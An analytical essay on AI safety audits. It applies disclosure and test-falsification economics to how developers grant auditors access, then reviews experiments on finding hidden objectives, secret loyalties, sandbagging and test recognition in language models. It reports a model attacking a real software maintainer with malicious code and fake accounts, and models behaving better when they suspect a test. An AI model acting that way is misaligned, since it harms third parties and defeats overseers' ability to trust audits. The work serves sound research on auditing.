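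Suppose the firm must instead fix its trial policy before it learns its quality. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so no policy can make the firm's products look better than they are across all the qualities it might turn out to have. Only dispersion is left to consider, and it helps a firm only when the average buyer values the product at little more than it costs to make, or less, so that the firm must rely on enthusiasts. The firm then commits to trials only at low quality, or to none at all. In another example, with higher production costs, a firm that commits in advance offers a trial only if its quality is below about 0.08. A firm that decides afterwards offers one only if its quality is above 0.23 or 0.83. (That example has two equilibria.)

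The models therefore differ mainly in timing. A developer that negotiates access for a finished AI model has usually tested it already, so the version in which better firms offer more fits more closely. Dispersion doesn't apply to audits, because auditors have no personal taste in models and pay no price. Providing access burdens the developer whether or not the model is safe, and the burden differs between companies. A large developer may offer more because it has staff to spare. An auditor therefore learns more by comparing a developer's offer with its earlier offers than with those of other developers.

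A developer that signs standing access terms for all its future models does so before it knows how safe they will be, so the terms don't show whether its next model is safe. A departure from them might. If a developer gave auditors 30 days with each of its last three models but offers 10 days with the fourth, the auditor should ask why.

An offer that separates safe developers from unsafe ones may still be modest. In the illustrative model of an audit, unsafe developers stop copying safe ones at a depth of 0.47. A safe developer that sets the terms therefore has no reason to go much deeper, although it could tolerate far more.

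### When a seller keeps evidence back

The sellers so far could only hint at quality through the terms they offered. Koessler and Skreta (2019), in *Selling with evidence*, also let sellers provide proof, such as a certificate that only the seller of a good product can show. In their example, the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and there are two equally common kinds of buyer.

| | Keen buyer's value | Ordinary buyer's value |
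|---|---|---|
| Good product | 5 | 3 |
| Bad product | 1 | 2 |

If sellers can only post a price, the seller of a good product shows the certificate and charges 3, which both kinds of buyer will pay. Buyers infer that a product without a certificate is bad, so its seller earns only 1 on average.

A more elaborate contract helps the seller of the bad product. Before showing any evidence, the seller offers a price of 3 with a rebate of 1 if no certificate appears. The buyer expects to pay 2.5. The product is worth 3 on average to a keen buyer and 2.5 to an ordinary one, so both accept. The seller of a good product still earns 3, but the seller of a bad one now earns 2. A keen buyer who gets the bad product has paid 2 for something worth 1, and would have refused if the evidence had come first.

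Sellers in this model gain by keeping quality secret until the buyer has committed. Auditors don't pay, but they can commit in other ways. If a developer announces that a respected group is testing its model, and the group has agreed not to comment until the end, the developer benefits from some of the group's reputation before showing the group anything. An auditor can avoid this by asking for the crucial records first, or by keeping the right to withdraw publicly if they don't arrive.

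The rebate is worth copying because it sets a consequence for missing evidence before anyone knows whether the evidence exists. An audit agreement could require a longer audit, and a mention of the delay in the published report, if the developer has not produced its internal test reports by the tenth day. This works only if a safe developer can produce something that an unsafe one can't. Training records showing that the developer never penalised the model's chain of thought might qualify, but a signed statement that the model is safe would not, since any developer can sign one.

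### Why silence should look bad

Suppose five developers have verified safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each wants to look as safe as possible. If all five kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 60, for each. The developers with 80 and 100 would do better to publish. Readers would then assume an average of 40 for the remaining three, so the developer with 60 would publish too. That would leave 20 and 40, with an average of 30, so the developer with 40 would also publish. Only the worst developer would stay silent, and readers could work out that its score is 20.

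This argument is called unravelling, and Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace it to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). Many firms still keep quiet, and Lubensky and Schmidbauer cite several studies in which compulsory disclosure seemed to make a difference, though disclosure laws would be unnecessary if unravelling always worked. The argument assumes that publishing is free, that nobody can forge a score, that readers know each developer has a score, and that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Economists have tested the last assumption in the laboratory.

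If publishing has a known cost, readers can still learn much from a developer's silence. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and publishing costs 0.1. Developers below 0.2 stay silent. Readers assume that a silent developer has the group's average quality of 0.1, so a developer at 0.2 would raise its rating by only 0.1 if it published, which just covers the cost. The unravelling therefore stops before every developer publishes, but readers still know that any silent developer is in the bottom fifth.

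Silence is much harder to interpret when some parties have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers hold back information that would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings, such as earnings forecasts, because investors can't be sure the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news.

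The size of this effect is easy to calculate if quality again lies evenly between 0 and 1. Let a share p of developers have no evidence, for reasons unrelated to quality. The others hide any quality below some threshold t. Readers who meet silence then face a mixture of the p developers without evidence, whose average quality is 1/2, and the (1 − p)t who are hiding something, whose average is t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so

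[p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p)t] = t,

which gives t = √p/(1 + √p). The share of all developers who keep quiet comes to √p.

| Share with no evidence (p) | Qualities the others hide | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0% | None |
| 1% | Lowest 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | Lowest 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 25% | Lowest 33% | 50% | 50% |
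| 50% | Lowest 41% | 71% | 29% |

Even a few developers with no evidence make it possible for many others to hide theirs. If 1 developer in 100 has no evidence, another 9 can hide what they have and pass as having none. If 25 in 100 have none, another 25 hide theirs, and readers estimate the quality of any silent developer at 1/3. That estimate is too low for the developers with no evidence, whose average is 1/2, and too high for those hiding it, whose average is 1/6.

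*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) has the same threshold rule. It also concludes that, for a given threshold, readers should think worse of a silent sender the more likely that sender is to have information. An auditor who knows that a developer ran a cyberattack test in March can therefore infer more from a missing result than one who knows only that developers often run such tests.

This gives developers a reason to skip tests they expect to go badly, because a developer that never ran a test can truthfully say it is not withholding the result. Lubensky and Schmidbauer note a similar concern in earlier research, that compulsory disclosure may lead firms to gather less information. A rule that developers must publish their test results therefore also needs to specify which tests they must run.

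### Reading a redaction

A trade secret can have the same effect as missing evidence. If a developer would never publish a passage because a rival could copy its training method, the auditor learns nothing about safety from the passage's absence. The table above then applies with p as the share of developers who have a genuine secret, assuming that safe and unsafe developers are equally likely to have one.

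Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, calls information proprietary if its release could change a firm's future earnings. A training method clearly qualifies. A sentence stating whether the model passed a safety test usually gives rivals little to copy, although it may embarrass the developer. An audit report may include both in the same paragraph, and a developer that wants to hide the test result can cite the training method as its reason. Dye studied mixtures of proprietary and nonproprietary information to explain why managers disclose selectively even when they can prove what they say.

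Security is another genuine reason to withhold information. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same, and outsiders can rarely judge how much harm a particular passage would do. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which brings the common models of voluntary disclosure into one framework, predicts less disclosure as uncertainty about such costs grows, once that uncertainty is large enough.

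A published reason for each redaction can help if it describes what was removed. Suppose half of developers have a good reason to black out the method that defeated their safeguards, but only 1% have a good reason to black out whether any method succeeded. By the formula, developers hide the lowest 41% of results in the first case and the lowest 9% in the second. A reader can't tell which case applies from "removed for security" alone, but can be much more suspicious if the label is "removed: whether the attack succeeded".

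Unchecked reasons are less useful, because a developer with bad news will choose the label that innocent developers use most. Someone the public trusts would have to read the full text and confirm the reason. In the example with p at 25%, readers could then rate a developer with a confirmed secret at the average of 1/2 instead of 1/3. A developer whose reason failed the check could no longer pass for an innocent one, so unravelling would resume among the rest. The auditor is well placed to do this if its agreement lets it tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction.

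Checking helps even when only some readers can do it. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. In the uniform example with p at 25%, suppose half of readers can find out whether a silent developer has evidence, and the developer cares about the average opinion of all readers. It then hides only the lowest 23% of results, compared with 33% when no readers can find out. If all readers could find out, it would hide nothing.

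Auditors also need to know when evidence was obtained. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) considers a sender who may obtain evidence at one time and show it at another. If the evidence is undated, the sender can influence how old it appears, and may then hold back even good evidence for a while. An auditor who receives an undated test report therefore can't tell whether it concerns the current model or a version from months ago, and can't treat a short silence as bad news. Putting a date and a model version on every result would solve both problems.

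Penalties for withholding information can backfire. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) considers a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they later discover that the seller withheld an estimate of the asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages rise or discovery becomes more likely, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. Fines paid to a government would not reassure users in that way, so the warning applies mainly to liability to customers.

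### When the developer says that access is impossible

A developer may refuse a form of access by saying it has no way to provide it, for example, that it can't let outsiders read a model's activations without exposing the weights. The auditor often can't tell whether that is true, because the developer knows its systems better than the auditor does.

*Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) models this kind of concealment. One party privately knows which options are feasible, including which tests are possible, and may reveal only some of them. It can't invent options, and once it reveals one, everyone can see what that option would achieve. The other party announces in advance how it will respond to each possible list of revealed options.

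If the second party knew what was feasible, it could threaten the worst treatment available for any incomplete list. When it doesn't know, carrying out that threat would also punish developers who really have little to offer. The rule must instead ensure that nobody does worse by revealing more. It need not reward every addition, and in Gan and Li's solution the reward is sometimes the same across a range of lists.

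A developer that volunteers white-box access should not get a harsher verdict or a longer delay than it would have got by claiming that such access was impossible. This condition is easily broken, because white-box access may turn up problems that an API test would miss, and a developer that expects this has a reason to claim that technical obstacles prevent it. The auditor could offset the developer's risk by giving stronger endorsements for deeper access and stating plainly when a verdict rests on shallow tests.

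How hard an auditor can press a developer depends on what it can do without the developer's cooperation. Gan and Li find that the party setting the rule does at least as well when it has more options of its own. After a refusal, an auditor can still publish something only if it has another way to test the model, such as using the public version through an ordinary customer account.

### Leaving without anyone knowing

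A silent exit lets a developer leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part. This prevents unravelling from starting, because people can't think less of a developer for staying silent if they don't know it had anything to disclose.

Suppose 20 developers could take part in an assessment and 4 do. Each of the 4 sees its result before deciding whether to stay. Readers don't know which companies took part, so they assume an 80% chance that any given developer has no evidence. By the formula, a participant leaves if its result is below 0.47. Readers then put every silent developer at 0.47, compared with 0.50 if there had been no assessment. Leaving therefore lowers a participant's rating by only 0.03, and the 16 companies that never joined are marked down by the same amount.

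If the names of the 4 are public from the start, readers know which of them are missing from the final report. They can no longer mistake a missing participant for one of the 16 outsiders, so the participants' results unravel as the five scores did.

Developers have a reason to prefer the silent version. Suppose a developer doesn't yet know its result and cares only about how safe it looks. If it can exit silently, it publishes a good result and hides a bad one, so readers' opinion of it averages 0.61, compared with 0.47 if it stays out. If participants' names are public, it has to accept bad results along with good ones, and its average is 0.50 whether it joins or not. Developers therefore need some other reason to join publicly, such as access to government contracts or cheaper insurance.

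Publishing the names of participating developers also leaves gaps if the scope of each audit is secret. A developer could take part, have its auditor test only chat conversations, and publish a clean report while its autonomous coding agents went untested. Readers would not know whether the agents were outside the agreement or had produced a bad result. Publishing the scope at the start removes that doubt. A developer can still negotiate a narrow scope, but readers can see it and ask why.

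Making participation public may also lead a developer that expects a poor result to decline the invitation instead of leaving halfway. If invitations are secret, readers again can't distinguish that developer from companies that were never invited. Publishing the list of invitations would show who refused. The reasons would still be unclear, because a small company may lack the staff and a large one may fear for its trade secrets, but readers could compare each refusal with what similar companies agreed to.

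### Preparing a model for a known test

So far, the developer could withhold evidence but not fake it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests that the tested party can cheat. Its main example is car emissions tests, which manufacturers cheated by installing defeat devices, software that recognised test conditions and reduced emissions until the test was over.

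In their model, a product is acceptable if its true quality is at least 0. The manufacturer wants approval whatever the quality, and it can secretly make the product appear better than it is, though faking a larger improvement costs more. The test designer knows this and chooses how likely a product is to pass at each apparent quality.

The results depend on how much faking reduces the faker's payoff. In one of the paper's illustrations, true quality is uniformly distributed between −3 and 2, approval is worth 1, and faking an improvement of size d reduces the payoff by γ × d/(1 + d), where γ sets the scale. The table gives the chance of approval under the best test for three values of γ.

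| Expense of faking (γ) | Apparent quality that gets the best chance of approval | Acceptable product | Product just below 0 | Product at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 5% |

When faking is expensive, the test designer sets the pass mark at 1, although a quality of 0 is acceptable. The maker of a product just below 0 would have to spend slightly more than approval is worth to fake a quality of 1, so it doesn't try. The maker of a product at 0.5 can fake a quality of 1 by spending about 0.67, and does so. All acceptable products pass and all others fail, even though some makers of acceptable products cheated. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best test has to induce it.

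As faking gets easier, the designer has to let some bad products through, because a maker with some chance of approval gains less by faking its way to the top score. At the level in the table where faking is easiest, the designer must also reject some acceptable products. If faking takes no effort, every product can look perfect and the test provides no information.

A developer that knows the questions in a safety audit can train its model to answer them well. It can also add filters for the test period, or submit a more cautious version than the one it plans to release. If the questions are fixed and public, this may take very little effort, and even a perfect score would then be weak evidence of safety. The auditor can make faking harder by keeping its questions secret and checking that the model it tested is the model the developer releases. It can also set a stricter pass mark than safety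 requires, as the designer in the example does.

The model is less helpful in two respects. In it, falsification never improves the product, whereas a developer that trains an AI system to refuse dangerous requests before an audit may make it safer. Preparation alone is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The model's best test also sometimes approves products it should reject, which may be tolerable for exhaust fumes but would be much harder to accept if one bad approval could cause a disaster.

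A test designer who can see how much falsification took place can discount a high score accordingly. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that this helps most when faking is easy. To detect falsification in an AI audit, the auditor could compare the model's answers to familiar questions with its answers to new ones, or compare its behaviour during the audit with records of ordinary use.

The possibility of faking also limits what an auditor can learn by waiting. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation and decides at each moment whether to hire, fire or keep testing. The employer can look for failures, which only a bad worker who slacks produces, or for passes, which only high effort produces. A bad worker can imitate a good one, but only by making an effort they would rather avoid. The employer can't commit to a plan in advance.

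Cetemen and Dilmé prove that a period of testing only for failures can't end in hiring. If a long enough clean record led to a job, a bad worker close to that point would have a lot to lose by failing and would start to imitate a good one. The clean record would then stop being informative just when the employer wanted to rely on it. To prevent this imitation, the employer has to weaken the test as the record grows. The employer's confidence rises to a certain level and stays there until a pass or a failure decides the outcome.

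Safety audits mostly look for failures too, and the formula for audit depth assumes that an unsafe model will keep showing hazards at the same rate no matter how close it is to approval. If the developer can suppress those hazards for the length of the audit with moderate effort, further weeks without an incident add less evidence of safety than the formula implies. The auditor then needs evidence that a safe developer can supply more easily than an unsafe one, such as training records or logs from before the audit began.

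## Experiments on what auditors find at each access level

A screen works only if auditors with deeper access are more likely to expose an unsafe model. Researchers can check this by planting a flaw in a model, giving auditors different tools or information, and counting how many find the flaw.

Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring) and then trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that direct questions did not reveal the objective, but that sparse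 autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, could recover it. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model may reveal in the user's role what it has learned to conceal as the assistant.

Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate for each kind of access, and human auditors can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Several later studies therefore used AI auditors, which can start from scratch hundreds of times.

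### The case for looking inside the model

Before these experiments, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued for deeper access. It pointed out that a model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors who can only send prompts must guess which ones matter. They may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

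Casper and colleagues argued that auditors would find more flaws if they could also use white-box attacks, fine-tuning and tools for studying the model's internals. They also argued that company records would help auditors aim their tests and trace problems to the data that caused them. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated, but their paper surveys techniques and doesn't compare auditors who have different access to the same model.

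*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box testing. Such tests show how the system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk for the developer. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than this.

### Chat, special prompts and internal tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare auditing tools. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

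The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with black-box tools in which another AI model wrote many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 51.6% when these prompts supplied the opening words of the target's reply, to 53.2% when the target wrote the user's side of the conversation, and to 58.0% when the target continued plain text outside any conversation. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for these techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

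White-box tools helped with only some of the models:

| Source of the planted behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average | Best black-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat | 82.6% |
| Example conversations | Milder | About the same as chat | Modest gains |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

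The auditor struggled partly because it used the tools badly. One white-box tool altered the target's internal activity to make the target more honest, but the target then often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on them. In another case, sparse autoencoders revealed concepts from competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests. The auditor still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable auditors may make better use of such clues.

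These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean result should raise an auditor's confidence that a model is safe. If the auditor catches 58% of flawed models and never accuses a sound one, a clean result raises that confidence from 50% to 70%, by the formula that links audit depth to belief. Confidence rises to 61% with chat alone, and to 56% for the hardest group of models, where the tools succeeded in 22.2% of runs on average.

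Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also compared black-box and white-box methods directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model followed coded instructions, another tailored its advice to the user's gender, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller AI model, acting as the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. When the auditor could write the start of the target's reply (for example, "My secret is:") or have it speak as the user, it correctly guessed the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, although random guessing would get the gender right half the time. Almost none of the methods helped the auditor guess the secret word.

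White-box methods improved the guesses less. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so its internal activity may contain no trace of it. The internal evidence helped much more when the researchers asked ordinary questions that required the model to use its secret. An auditor with white-box access may therefore still need to know which questions will trigger the behaviour it is looking for.

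"Black-box" access also includes methods that most customers can't use. One is having the model complete the user's message, which Cywiński and colleagues describe as a non-standard form of access. A developer could give an auditor only its ordinary chat interface and call this black-box access, but the auditor then couldn't use the techniques that worked best in both studies. The best tools in *AuditBench* also needed many prompts, so capping the auditor's usage could matter as much as refusing to share the weights.

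### What the auditor knows before it starts

Lamerton and Roger varied the auditor's knowledge instead of its access. They trained versions of an open model, Qwen 2.5, to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. The main versions did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 in 40 similar conversations without the trigger.

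The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and the methods described above, with prompts that reflected what the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Replies that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| What kind of conversation triggers the loyalty | 0% |
| Which politician benefits | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model |

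The zeros across the seven trained models are based on 3,150 replies to a small number of handwritten prompts. An auditor who didn't know the politician could test every plausible name with every plausible trigger. With 200 names, 10 triggers and 20 runs per pair, that would take 40,000 runs.

Even an auditor who knew both the politician and the trigger would have had trouble with false alarms. Lamerton and Roger gave this information to Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model puts another through invented scenarios. The smallest trained model showed the loyalty in 40% of 20 runs, but the same model without the training gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

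Looking at the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations, drew 100 samples at random, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, 5 of the 7 samples with the highest rating were harmful. At 6.25% it was 3 of 5, and at about 3% it was 1 of 3. These counts are tiny, but one such sample would be enough to start an investigation, and the monitor could work without the politician's name.

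A random sample of 100 would be much less useful if the harmful examples were rarer. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during a model's initial training. If an attacker hid those 250 among a million others, the sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing even one. The auditor would need to scan most of the data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might craft examples that look innocent.

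Casper and colleagues' claims have therefore had mixed support. Charnock and colleagues still cited them in January 2026 for the view that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, and the secret-loyalty experiment supports that view. The experiment also gives some support to the claim that auditors can trace problems to training data. The benefit of studying a model's internals has been less consistent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors looking for deliberate underperformance classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five once it could train them. None of these studies tested whether auditors find more failures by searching with gradients than by only sending prompts.

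A higher level of access therefore does not always reveal more. The illustrative model of an audit combined all forms of access into one number, "depth", but in practice an auditor could learn less from months of prompting a secretly loyal model than from an afternoon with the right training files. A developer that knew about the loyalty could allow those months of prompting with little risk that the auditor would discover it.

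### Asking a model and watching it work

Research at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that when an auditor asks a model what it would do, the answers can be a poor guide to its behavior. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test at AISI by submitting malicious code to a real person's software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

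Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. The model had been working from a summary of its earlier progress, and the researchers edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With four or more such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the researchers instead had it resume the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When they also inserted a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

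Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. An auditor who relied on an interview could still have been reassured about a model that would attack a stranger two hours into a difficult task.

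Järviniemi and colleagues call access to the chain of thought crucial to understanding the incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned there that the maintainer was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers keep such files too. However, reading the chain of thought would not have been a reliable way to detect attacks, because only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

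### Models that recognise the test

In these replays, the researchers saw the models misbehave. Auditors have a harder problem if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored highest in their family, and all three companies have since released newer models.

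The scores depend partly on how the researchers ask. Questions that worked well for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Transcripts written by Claude models also looked more like real use to every model that judged them, so the choice of comparison material can change the ranking. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, if the models answer honestly.

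A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other studies, which found that the size and direction of the effect differ between models. A model may also behave more safely because of what it learned about tests during training, even when it never mentions being tested. An auditor who searches the chain of thought for remarks such as "this is probably a test" will therefore miss some cases.

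Results AISI published in October 2026 show how this affects a comparison between models. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer models did both more often. Although the lower attack rates look like a large improvement in safety, Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit them to better alignment, because the models may have become better at spotting the test.

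A clean result can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code either, but when it held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might have attacked an easier target. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, which is more reassuring if the same reasoning would hold outside a test.

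Awareness of being tested can also distort a bad result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed that the consequences were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated. Auditors can therefore still learn from a failed test when the model suspects a simulation, but they learn much less from a passed one.

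In the illustrative model, if an unsafe model recognises the whole audit and behaves well 2% of the time, a clean result can raise an auditor's confidence from 50% to at most 98%, however long the audit lasts. If it does so 45% of the time, the limit is 69%. The 2% and 45% are figures for Mythos 5, one from its unprompted reasoning and the other from its answers to a direct question. The auditor needs to know how often an unsafe model would notice the test and change its behaviour because of it, which neither figure measures and nobody has measured well.

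Auditors can make tests harder for models to recognise. AISI simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often there than in Petri's usual scenarios. To build such a simulation, an auditor needs to know what the developer's real systems and tasks look like, which is another reason to ask for internal records as well as access to the model.

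### How planted flaws differ from real audits

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on a narrow set of examples tends to change a small and recognisable part of its internal activity. A flaw that emerges over months of ordinary training may be more spread out. In an early version of the study by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box methods looked unrealistically effective because training had biased the models' internal activity towards their secrets. The advantage shrank after the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

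Other features of the experiments make planted flaws harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, and before that training the models often revealed their flaws when asked. A natural flaw in a model without such training might come out in an ordinary conversation. It is therefore unclear whether the 58% success rate overstates or understates how often a real audit would succeed.

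The auditors in these experiments also had unusually good reason to keep looking. The one in *AuditBench* knew that every model contained a planted behaviour, and it had to name ten candidates each time, so it could never report a clean result. Its success rates therefore don't measure how often it would flag a sound model. To illustrate with two invented figures, suppose that 5% of real models have a serious hidden flaw and that an auditor flags 20% of the sound ones. If it also catches 58% of the flawed ones, only about 13% of the models it flags would be flawed.

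Including sound models in an experiment helps to measure whether auditors can tell them from flawed ones. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) has an AI auditor examine both sound models and models with planted flaws. The researchers checked beforehand that each flawed model answered in the same form as its sound counterpart, so that a stray error message couldn't reveal the flaw.

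None of these experiments includes a developer that knows about the flaw, sets the terms of access and stands to lose if the auditor finds it. The researchers decided what each auditor could see and supplied all of it. Lamerton and Roger's monitor, for example, drew its 100 samples from the complete training data. A developer with a secretly loyal model could hand over everything except the harmful examples, and the auditor would find nothing wrong with the rest. A closer test of graded access would let the team that planted the flaw choose what to share and pay them each time the auditor missed it.

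## Experiments on trials, disclosure and auditors outside AI

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, or any other that changes what an AI developer gains from honesty and then measures whether it discloses the truth. The best evidence on incentives comes from other fields, and each study tests only one step in the argument for graded access.

The closest study about AI, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), examines haste. Its 338 participants played developers in two-player races. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

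Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Their opponents' choices and progress mattered more. In the fullest regression, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, and players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed, so a second experiment needs to confirm them.

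The illustrative model of an audit assumes that a developer weighs its own gains and losses and ignores its rivals. These players did not behave that way, but they had no private knowledge of safety and nothing to disclose. A company that takes months over a decision might also respond more to a 90% risk than someone in a short game.

### Paying factory auditors to tell the truth

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as AI developers often do. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that could cost 40,000 rupees to carry out properly, which suggests some auditors were skipping measurements.

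For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years. From 473 factories around the state's two largest cities, they picked about half at random for a four-part reform and left the rest under the old rules.

| Change in Gujarat | Nearest choice in AI auditing |
|---|---|
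| The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random | Somebody other than the developer picks the auditor |
| A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees | A levy or public fund pays enough to cover the work |
| Another team repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factory | A second team repeats part of the audit |
| In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000 | The auditor's pay depends on how well its results hold up |

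Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The second team took its own measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the second team found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The reform cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

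In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories under the reformed rules than at the others. An auditor that skews its reports to suit a client may therefore report honestly when someone else hires, pays and checks it.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, although the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41). A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, but they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

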